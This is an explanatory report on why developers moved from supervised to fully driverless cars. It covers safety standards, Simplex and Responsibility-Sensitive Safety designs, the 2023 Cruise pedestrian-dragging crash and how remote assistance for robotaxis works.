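Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with people from these teams. The company's announcement, reposted by Metasurfing (2010), names Urmson, technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team in 2007; Mike Montemerlo, who led Stanford's software work in 2005; and Anthony Levandowski, who entered a self-balancing motorcycle in one of the desert races. Sebastian Thrun of Stanford led the project. Carnegie Mellon University (2010) counted eight people with ties to the university on a team of about 15. The team's seven Toyota Priuses and one Audi had by then covered 140,000 miles with little human help, and more than 1,000 miles with none.

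The racers had not yet decided what to sell. In October 2010, Urmson told the university that it was too early to know whether the work would lead to a fully robotic car, an accident-avoidance system or something else.

### The commuting employees

Google first chose to build a system for motorways that a driver would supervise. John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, described this system as a quick way to get to market. He said in a 2020 video that the company had called the product "Autopilot" (Crider, 2020).

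By this time, DARPA (2014) listed the information technology industry among those driving the field. Google's team believed it was close to a product. Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* quotes Astro Teller, head of the research division that housed the project, as saying that in autumn 2012 the team thought it had finished.

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how Google then lent automated Lexuses to employees from outside the team for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Many enjoyed it, and one found she now had the energy to exercise and cook in the evening. But people soon stopped watching the road, even though they had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was recording them. One man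 turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged, then gave up shared driving. It cited a study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control.

Krafcik later gave a more dramatic account. According to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), he showed reporters film from 2013 of employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. He said the company decided to drop autopilot features within a couple of days of the nap. The earlier account gives a different year and suggests a slower decision. Krafcik joined only in 2015, so he hadn't seen these events himself.

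None of them gives the number of people who stopped paying attention or how often it happened. The trial's evidence was a set of alarming observations by a company that later competed with carmakers selling driver assistance. The basic sequence is still credible, because Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014) reported it at the time. It also fits the experiments on vigilance and takeover described earlier, as well as recent crashes. The NTSB found in March 2026 that overreliance on automation had contributed to the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

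### A car with nothing to take over

In May 2014 Google announced a small electric car with two seats and no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. A passenger therefore could not take over driving if the automated system failed. Google's *Just press go* describes buttons for starting and stopping, a screen showing the route, and plans for about a hundred cars.

Google had also changed where the car would drive. The employees' Lexuses ran on motorways, but the new prototype had a top speed of 25 miles an hour. That made stopping a far more useful response to trouble, because a slow car on a town street can usually stop without much danger. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres from 25 miles an hour and about 70 metres from 65 (using v²/2a).

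Developers designed the car to work without a driver before they tested it on public roads without one. When the prototypes began driving in Mountain View, California, in the summer of 2015, they carried safety drivers and had a removable steering wheel and pedals. Later, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one from a park to a doctor's office. X, the research division, describes this on its website as the first fully self-driving trip on public roads.

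### Why not better driver assistance?

Google's trial showed that supervised automation was risky, but a company could respond to that in several ways. It could watch drivers more closely, or automate less so that they stayed busy. The argument for going further depends on what happens as assistance improves. Suppose a car gets into difficulty f times per mile, and the driver fails to deal with a fraction m of these cases. Then

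crashes per mile = f × m.

In an invented but plausible example, a car needs help every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one case in a hundred, so it crashes once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the car ten times more reliable, so it needs help only every 10,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and now misses one case in ten, the car still crashes once every 100,000 miles, and the driver is more comfortable but no safer.

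Removing the driver sets m to 1, unless the car can detect its own difficulty and stop safely. To match the same crash rate, the software must then fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 miles, which is one tenth the failure rate of the improved car. Urmson acknowledged the size of this gap, writing that the carmakers' approach required a smaller technical step but that drivers would be inattentive and their skills would fade. His argument is a good reason to avoid partial automation, but it doesn't show that anyone can achieve full autonomy.

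### The 94 per cent

The best-known argument for replacing drivers is that they cause nearly all crashes. *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (Urmson, 2015) says that 94 per cent of accidents are "caused by human error". The figure came from a two-page memo published three months earlier, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015).

The memo draws on a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators went to the scene and normally assigned each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent, and could not determine it in the rest. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41 per cent involved a failure to notice something and 33 per cent involved a bad decision, such as going too fast for a bend. NHTSA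 stated that the critical reason was not the cause of the crash and did not assign fault.

Suppose a driver looking at a phone misses a badly placed stop sign and hits a car at a junction with poor sight lines. The critical reason is inattention, though moving the sign or rebuilding the junction might also have prevented the crash. Figures above 90 per cent had circulated for decades before the memo. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a 1980 British study with a figure of 95 per cent and a 2001 American study with 99 per cent. Some of these studies also counted errors by pedestrians, or errors that only contributed to the crash.

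According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, the US Department of Transportation and state agencies soon dropped the caveat and turned the finding into "94% of serious crashes", often while promoting automated vehicles. Google's research division applied the percentage to the 1.25 million people who die on the world's roads each year, although the survey covered only the United States and was not limited to fatal crashes. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, objected publicly in January 2022, and NHTSA removed the claim from its website within days. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she complained that self-driving companies had used the claim to suggest their cars would simply fix the problem.

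Even if the figure of 94 per cent were correct, it would be little help in judging whether people or computers drive better. People do almost all the driving, so they will be the last link in the chain of causes in almost all crashes, however well or badly they drive. A survey of crashes also leaves out the occasions when a driver saw a ball roll into the road and slowed down in time.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used the survey's case files to study which crashes automation would prevent. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) attributes 23 per cent of the crashes purely to errors of perception and 10 per cent to incapacity, such as drunkenness or sleep. The institute assumed that self-driving cars would avoid these crashes, about a third of the total, because their sensors would work perfectly and they could not be incapacitated.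 Preventing the others would require the cars to drive more cautiously than people choose to.

An industry consortium, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, replied that automated cars would also obey speed limits and traffic laws, which it said raised the share of avoidable crashes to 72 per cent, according to Fudzilla. The two sides disagree more about how the cars would be designed than about the crashes. Bad planning and decisions, including speeding, contributed to about 40 per cent of the crashes, and whether automated cars repeat them depends on whether their makers put safety ahead of passengers in a hurry. Both estimates also leave out new crashes that software would cause, such as the one that killed Elaine Herzberg.

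Driver assistance can prevent some crashes caused by human error, which weakens the argument that such errors justify full automation. Automatic braking, for example, can prevent a crash when a driver is distracted. The argument is stronger for drivers who are drunk, asleep or determined to speed, because a drunk driver can't supervise a level 2 car and a driver who can override a speed limiter may do so.

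### Taxis and people who cannot drive

A taxi company gains much less from partial automation than a private motorist does. Let w be the driver's hourly pay, c the hourly cost of everything else, and u the fraction of working hours with a paying passenger. Each hour of paid travel then costs

(w + c) / u.

*The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026), a study of Atlanta, cites an hourly operating cost of $26.35 for a ride-hailing car, including labour, and $50 to $70 for an eight-seat shuttle. A system that steers while the driver watches may reduce crashes, but its equipment adds to the cost of the car, and the driver must still be paid. Operators save on wages only when nobody has to be in the car, or at least when each remote worker can serve many cars.

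Removing the driver also changes who pays for an empty car. Sacra points out in its investment analysis, *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization*, that Uber's drivers can log off on a quiet afternoon, while Waymo still bears the cost of its cars. Sacra puts utilisation at about 35 per cent and says profitability requires closer to 55. That increase would reduce the ownership time each paid hour has to cover from 2.9 hours to 1.8. Sacra estimates that Waymo was approaching profit in San Francisco in the spring of 2026. Early that year, passengers still paid about 13 per cent more for Waymo than for Uber, according to SoftwareSeni, a software vendor.

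The economic argument is logically strong, but it probably explains the shape of the industry better than it explains Google's decision in 2013, when the product it abandoned was for commuters. Google co-founder Sergey Brin did mention cost later. In a 2015 letter to shareholders, quoted by Time, he hoped for transport that was "far more affordable" and open to people who can't drive.

Waymo says its second reason for removing the driver, after the employee trial, was the hope of helping people who can't drive. Driver assistance, however good, can't enable a blind person to travel alone. Urmson adds that older Americans' life expectancy drops steeply once they stop driving, but the study he cites found an association, and the illness that makes someone give up a licence may also shorten their life. Taxis already offer mobility to those who can afford them, and their drivers can help frail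 passengers from the front door to the car. Much of the benefit of removing the driver therefore depends on lower fares, though some people would value travelling without a stranger.

### The case for keeping people involved

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the most substantial objection in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* in October 2015. He had built and operated undersea vehicles and was a qualified pilot. He argued from history that engineers in one field after another had set out to remove people, but had found better ways of including them as the technology matured. He told IEEE Spectrum that the book contained 30 to 40 examples and that human judgement had tempered the automation in every one.

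Undersea explorers expected to send out robots that worked alone, but better communications made it more useful to keep in touch with them. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) reports Mindell's observation that even a little contact with people made the vehicles more effective. Planners of the Apollo programme first imagined astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up landing the spacecraft themselves, with a digital computer that gave them finer control. Soviet spacecraft were more automated because, in Mindell's view, their computers were less advanced. He added that airline pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

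These cases led Mindell to reject the idea that more automation means more progress. He wanted engineers to aim for a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten levels, where the operator can turn automation on and off as needed. He thought the pattern arose because full autonomy depends on engineers understanding the task and its surroundings before the trip begins, while people on the spot always meet things that nobody foresaw.

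Mindell called the driverless car a twentieth-century idea, and his student Erik Stayton traced its history. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015) opens with an empty car lurching down Broadway in 1925, steered by radio from the car behind. Newspapers wrote about a similar car as though it drove itself. Stayton argued that engineers and journalists had long treated complete autonomy as the natural end point and had paid too little attention to the alternatives that supervisory control offered.

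In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation, and SAE's after them, force designers to give up human control to get more automation. He drew the two as separate axes. A modern camera is high on both, since it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to shoot. An airbag needs high automation and low human control, because nobody could trigger it in time. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wanted designers to aim for high levels of both.

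Shneiderman favoured modest additions to cars, such as automatic slowing behind other vehicles, which designers could refine until drivers had less to do. Regional centres, like those for air traffic control, would then supervise thousands of cars and adjust speeds to the weather. People would still control the overall system, but no longer each car. A person in a regional centre would be too slow to brake for a child, just as a person would be too slow to fire an airbag, so Shneiderman's framework leaves room for a car that handles emergencies alone.

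The developers replied that a commuter is a poor substitute for a pilot. Waymo's employees were ordinary users of the product, and they stopped paying attention within weeks despite written promises and a camera. Mindell's examples mostly involved professionals with long training, and many of them had time to think. Submersible operators, for instance, can usually let the craft hover while they confer. He also left out machines that did lose their attendants, such as lifts and the metros of Kobe and Lille, though those were protected by shafts and fenced tracks. But in 2015 the developers lacked evidence for their own alternative. Mindell asked who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer, and no company had the long record of driverless miles needed to answer him.

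### Mindell's expectations, eleven years on

Mindell wrongly expected fully driverless vehicles to be confined to niches such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, where conditions are well controlled and change little. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) names six American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, where anyone with a smartphone can hail a Waymo. Sacra reports that Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week by April 2026, and that the Chinese company Baidu gave 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025. Mindell also predicted that people would be uncomfortable handing control to a big, opaque corporation. Many may be, but the ride counts show that plenty of people use driverless cars anyway.

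He was more accurate about private cars. He said most carmakers would add automated features and leave drivers to manage them, and they still mainly sell cars of that kind. Waymo deploys its cars only in fleets, in places it has prepared for, so its limited service areas still slightly resemble the niche he described. His prediction that collaborative automation would be the more successful approach is harder to judge. It has far more users, but the deaths in cars with Autopilot and BlueCruise show that giving a person final authority doesn't ensure that the person is paying attention.

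Mindell's broadest claim, that a person would remain somewhere in the network, has held. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any one time for its 3,000 cars, according to Human Progress. These agents give advice while the cars keep driving themselves, so they have much less direct control than the pilots and astronauts in Mindell's book.

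## What takes over inside the car when there is no driver?

Remote assistants can advise a driverless car, but they are too far away to correct a skid or brake for a child, so equipment inside the car has to do that. It also has to notice when part of the car is failing, as drivers do almost without thinking when a pedal feels soft or the steering pulls.

### The driver in the safety standard

Carmakers design electronic systems under ISO 26262, an international standard for dangers that arise when equipment malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (C0 to C3, how hard it is for the driver to avoid harm). The ratings together set an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the engineers must design and test the equipment. When no rating is zero,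 the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, and a total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

Suppose a car loses its braking assistance, which multiplies the force of the driver's foot. The resulting crash could kill someone (S3), and people brake on almost every trip (E4). If nearly all drivers could still stop by pressing much harder, engineers might rate the hazard C1. The three ratings add up to 8, which is level B. Without a driver, the same fault is rated C3 because nobody can press harder. The total rises to 10, which is level D, the strictest.

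Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose keeping the controllability scale but basing it on different evidence. They replace the driver's reaction with "transferability", the car's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. They add "predictability", which is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate the car's movements. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3, and they combine as

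controllability = min(3, T + penalty).

T is the transferability class, and the penalty is 0 for the two best predictability classes, 1 for the next and 2 for the worst. If a second braking system reliably takes over with slightly reduced performance, T is 1, and the hazard's rating returns to C1. If the car then brakes so erratically that following drivers can't anticipate it, the penalty could raise the rating to C2.

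Shinde and colleagues call this weighting illustrative and offer the result as supporting evidence alongside the standard's own rating. They also warn against counting the second brake twice, once to lower the hazard's rating and again as the measure that addresses it. This matters because a lower rating would let the manufacturer build the braking system to a lower standard.

ISO 26262 also has a gap that redefining controllability would not close. It addresses malfunctions, but a car that works as designed can still make a terrible decision. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call freedom from malfunctions "functional safety" and sound decision-making "nominal safety", and a driverless car needs both. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from equipment that works correctly but isn't good enough for the situation.

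### From sensor readings to steering

Most automated driving systems divide the driver's work into stages. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes these stages in Autoware, an open-source system. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects and an estimate of the car's own position. Planning software uses these to choose a path, represented as a series of waypoints, each with a position, heading and speed. Between perception and planning, a system has to predict where other road users will be in the next few seconds, since they may move into a path that is clear now.

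The last stage, trajectory tracking, turns the path into steering and acceleration. In one of Autoware's methods, the controller picks a waypoint ahead and works out the circular arc that would take the car there. If the waypoint is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the arc's curvature is

k = 2y / (x² + y²),

and the steering angle is arctan(Lk), where L is the distance between the axles. For a waypoint 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, a car with axles 2.8 metres apart needs about 3.2 degrees of steering. A version of the three-term controller that Minorsky devised for ships adjusts the speed. By default, the controller issues new commands every 0.03 seconds, in which time a car at 25 metres per second travels 75 centimetres.

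In Ishii's simulations, Autoware reached its waypoints to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. Ishii first proved that a simplified model of the controller would reach the waypoints, then used recordings of the real software to check whether it stayed within the limits the proof assumed. A car this accurate will also follow a bad path closely, so most of the danger lies in the earlier stages.

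Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, adds the function of choosing which goal to pursue at a given moment. A driver who gets a flat tyre stops trying to reach the airport and looks for somewhere to pull over. Software that replaces the driver must also be able to abandon the trip when necessary.

### Self-checks and spare parts

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, continuously monitored its cars' critical hardware and software and ranked failures by how much driving ability the car had left. The ranking appears in an engineering report by the consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

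| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor fault that creates no hazard | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on a backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
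| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The last three responses all end in a minimal risk condition, but a worse failure leaves the car with fewer places to stop.

The car must also check that it is still inside its operational design domain. Geographic limits are easy to enforce because the route planner can exclude any road outside the approved map. Weather limits are harder because the car has to estimate how thick the fog is with the same sensors that the fog impairs.

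To stop safely after a failure, a driverless car needs a second way to brake and steer, a separate power supply, and a computer that can take over from the main one. Waymo's safety reports describe all of these, including a second computer that runs constantly in the background and can bring the car to a stop.

Backup systems help most when they fail independently. Suppose each of two braking systems fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred disables both, perhaps because they share a power cable, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. For the same reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensor subsystems able to detect any object, so that one can catch what the other misses.

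Shinde and colleagues classify fallbacks by how much of the car's function they preserve. A fail-safe car stops, a fail-degraded car continues with limited function, for instance to reach the hard shoulder, and a fail-operational car continues at full performance on duplicate equipment. They also distinguish the fallback engineers designed from the one the car can achieve in a particular place. For example, a car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder has to stop in its lane if parked lorries fill the shoulder. The second distinction is probably the most useful part of their proposal because it makes manufacturers state where their fallbacks work.

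### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Duplicate equipment does not protect against a bad decision, because two computers running the same software will make the same mistake. The Simplex architecture, published in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely, instead uses two different controllers. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains how it works in a car. A complex controller normally drives, balancing safety against comfort, progress and fuel use. A much simpler one does little except keep the car safe, for example by braking. A decision module monitors the situation and switches to the simple controller when the car gets too close to danger. It can switch back once the danger has passed.

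The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 25 metres per second and the simple controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car needs 78 metres to stop (v²/2a). If the decision module waits until the lorry is 60 metres away, the car will hit it, even though nothing looks wrong at that point.

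The advantage of this design is that engineers need to prove only the simple controller and the decision module correct. The complex controller can contain millions of learned parameters that nobody understands, because the other two parts limit what it can do. The Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe came from the factory with automatic braking, a rudimentary version of this design, but Uber had switched it off to let its own software drive.

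The protection covers only situations for which somebody has written a rule. In other situations, Hasuo says, the complex controller operates on a best-effort basis. The simple controller can also respond harshly, so a car that switches to it too readily will brake hard in ordinary traffic and may surprise the driver behind.

### How far behind is far enough?

The decision module needs an exact definition of "too close". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye gave one in a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They aimed for a car that never causes a crash, but accepted that no car can guarantee to avoid every crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can't escape if the cars around it swerve into it.

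Their first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind goes on accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to apply afterwards, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

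With both cars at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives these gaps:

| | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car travels before braking | 13 m | 41 m |
| Rear car travels while braking | 88 m | 109 m |
| Front car travels while braking | 39 m | 39 m |
| Gap needed | 62 m | 111 m |

One extra second of response time adds 49 metres to the following distance, more than the 25 metres a car normally covers in a second, because the formula assumes that the rear car speeds up until it responds.

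If the gap falls below d, the rear car must begin braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This prevents a collision because the front car brakes harder. After the two cars' speeds become equal, the rear car is faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that it is positive at both points.

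The required gap depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 7 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap shrinks from 62 metres to 24. If instead the front car could stop instantly, the gap would grow from 62 metres to 101. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because excessive caution would block traffic. Even 62 metres is a long gap in a busy lane. At 2,000 cars an hour, roughly what human drivers achieve, 5-metre cars travelling at 25 metres per second are only 40 metres apart, so other drivers would keep moving into the space.

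*Slow Down, Move Over*, a formal-verification study from 2023, has a separate rule for cars approaching each other in one lane, because both must brake. If each car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with the same half-second response time, acceleration and braking as before, they need about 44 metres between them.

All of this assumes that the car correctly measures the position and speed of the vehicle ahead. If it measures the gap as 5 metres longer than it is, it loses 5 metres of margin. If it measures the vehicle's speed as 27 metres per second instead of 25, it loses another 6.5 metres. If it fails to detect the vehicle, the rule will not make it brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors in a separate, statistical part of their model, so the proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception, which needs other evidence. Hasuo describes attempts to build measurement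 errors into the rules, which helps when a distance is inaccurate but much less when the car has missed an object.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody in it stopped on top of a pedestrian in San Francisco and then drove on to find a better place to stop. Exponent's report, which Cruise commissioned, reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

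| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman entered the crossing on the far side of a junction, against the signal |
| −4.7 | She stopped in the next lane, in the path of a Nissan with a human driver |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, when the car was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software ordered it to brake and steer |
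| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to move again |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The car had detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. Its planning software checked whether either would cross the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the tracking became intermittent. When the car finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified object in the road ahead.

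Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is reasonable for a human driver, who may need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but harder to accept for a computer. When the Nissan struck her, the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from the point of impact, and at 17.6 miles an hour it could have stopped in less than half that distance. Exponent itself calculated that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, emphasizes that figure and adds that the car had earlier sped up while she was walking across its lane.

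The car's response after the impact reveals more about fallbacks. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. It located the impact from the object's last tracked position. The woman was so low and so close to the car that the lidar (laser) sensors used for this detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

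To pull over, the car had to stop in the outermost lane, where it already was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and drove on, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise said its own analysis had found the same causes.

Cruise's software would have responded differently if it had located the pedestrian correctly. Labelling her correctly would have made no difference, because after a collision the software gave every object that wasn't a vehicle the same protection as a pedestrian. One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

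The car eventually stopped because of a self-check designed for something else. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the monitoring software registered a fault in the car's ability to move accurately. Without that self-check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so more redundancy under ISO 26262 wouldn't have helped. Koopman objects to the idea of a minimal risk condition itself because, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. Getting out of traffic is usually sensible, but the car began moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for anyone in the remote assistance centre to look at the scene. Exponent also says an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit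 something and would have investigated before driving on.

A rough calculation supports staying put. If driving over a trapped person is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about one in a thousand. When a pedestrian has just disappeared in front of the bumper, the chance is well above that, even if a side impact is the most likely explanation. Responding only to the most likely explanation ignores how unequal the consequences are.

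Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one every three and a half months to three years. Most testing before release would miss a collision that rare, but the rate is still too high for a large fleet.

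### Can anyone check a learned driver?

Exponent could trace the Cruise failure to a wrong position and a wrong label on a map because the software stored both. In an end-to-end system, one large neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. Tesla moved Full Self-Driving to this approach in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its business on it. The approach is only partly new, since Cruise already used a learned model for prediction. But an end-to-end network doesn't have to produce a list of objects with positions and speeds, which a following-distance rule needs.

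Learned components are hard to verify in any arrangement. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, point to their fragility, especially when the conditions on the road differ from those in the training data. Methods that check every possible behaviour can't cope with networks of this size. Lindemann and colleagues recommend a statistical method that treats the network as a sealed box. Engineers collect K past errors, such as the distances between where the network predicted pedestrians would be and where they went, and sort them by size. The next error will be no larger than the one in position

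p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 99 past errors and δ = 0.05, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, a monitor can allow 1.2 metres around each predicted position and be right at least 95 per cent of the time.

For a car, 95 per cent is far too low. Reducing δ to one in a million requires at least 999,999 past errors, because with fewer the formula gives no finite limit. The new situation must also come from the same distribution as the old ones, and this may not hold in a first snowfall or an unfamiliar city. The method is better suited to deciding when a car should drive cautiously than to proving that it is safe.

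Developers have mostly responded by adding a separate check on the network. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was designed for this, since its rules apply to the car's actions regardless of how its software chose them. In January 2026, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz announced such a design for the new CLA, in which a learned system does most of the driving and a conventional one runs beside it as a safeguard. This closely resembles Simplex. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its driving model end to end but also has it output objects and road features, so that a separate layer in the car can check the proposed path.

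These answers make the learned driver easier to supervise, but they also make safety depend on how well the checking software perceives the road. If that software takes its list of objects from the network it is checking, it may miss the same pedestrian. If it has its own sensors and software, it will sometimes detect hazards that aren't there, and engineers will have to choose between false alarms and late braking, as Uber did in Tempe. The CLA, as a level 2 car, has a further safeguard that a robotaxi lacks, a driver who must still watch the road.

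## Who still watches over a driverless car?

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, but people in offices and on the roadside still help it when it gets stuck. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers how this work is organised. The developers described the work in some detail, but none would say how often its vehicles need help.

### Advice, driving, monitoring and retrieval

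Journalists often call all of this "teleoperation", which covers several jobs with different answers to the question of who is driving.

| Kind of help | What the person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The automated driving system |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance | The distant person |
| Fleet monitoring | Watches the state of the fleet and its queue of requests, and can call cars in | The automated driving system |
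| Roadside help | Goes to the car and, if necessary, drives it away or tows it | The person at the scene, once in the driver's seat |

Most of the seven companies allow only remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the specialists who support Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If no specialist responds, the lorry must reach safety on its own, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors its advisers' workload and reduces the number of cars in service if the advisers can't keep up.

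Roadside help is the least automated part of the business. According to a Waymo support page, a specialist will drive out to passengers, unlock the car and get into the driver's seat. The cars can't drive with a door ajar, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which retells a Washington Post report, describes tow-truck drivers who earn more than $20 for closing one that a passenger left open. Police officers and firefighters have also had to move stalled Waymo cars in at least six emergencies, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). In one, a highway patrol officer drove the car off a motorway near Redwood City about half an hour after the call.

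### A blocked lane

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains remote assistance with the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software can't tell which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends a request, which Waymo's system passes to a free agent trained to handle that type. The software stays in control of the car and keeps working on the problem while it waits. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered.

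If the question is still open, the agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The simplest answer is to say which lane is closed. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it to consider.

The software then checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment, and can accept, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the traffic, and the car drove on. The exchange usually takes seconds. The agent then returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

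The automated driving system therefore remains the driver, even while the car is stopped, unless the advice fails and a roadside worker has to get in.

Agents intervene, as Sheridan's supervisors did, but they don't monitor the car. This spares them from watching for rare events over long periods, which people do badly. However, they can help only if the software recognises that it needs help. In the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car moved off again before anyone in the assistance centre could look at the scene. An agent also has only a few seconds to understand a scene they haven't been following, whereas some of Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves at least a quarter of an hour to do the same with their plant.

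### What a network delay changes

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay between car and agent as 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. A remote driver would face the delay twice, once while the picture travels to them and again while their command travels back. With 250 milliseconds each way, the car would travel 5.6 metres after an event before it received a command, even if the driver reacted instantly.

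Delay matters much less for advice. If a stationary car already has to wait several seconds for an answer, another fifth of a second makes little difference. But the scene may change before the answer arrives, so the car has to check that the answer still applies.

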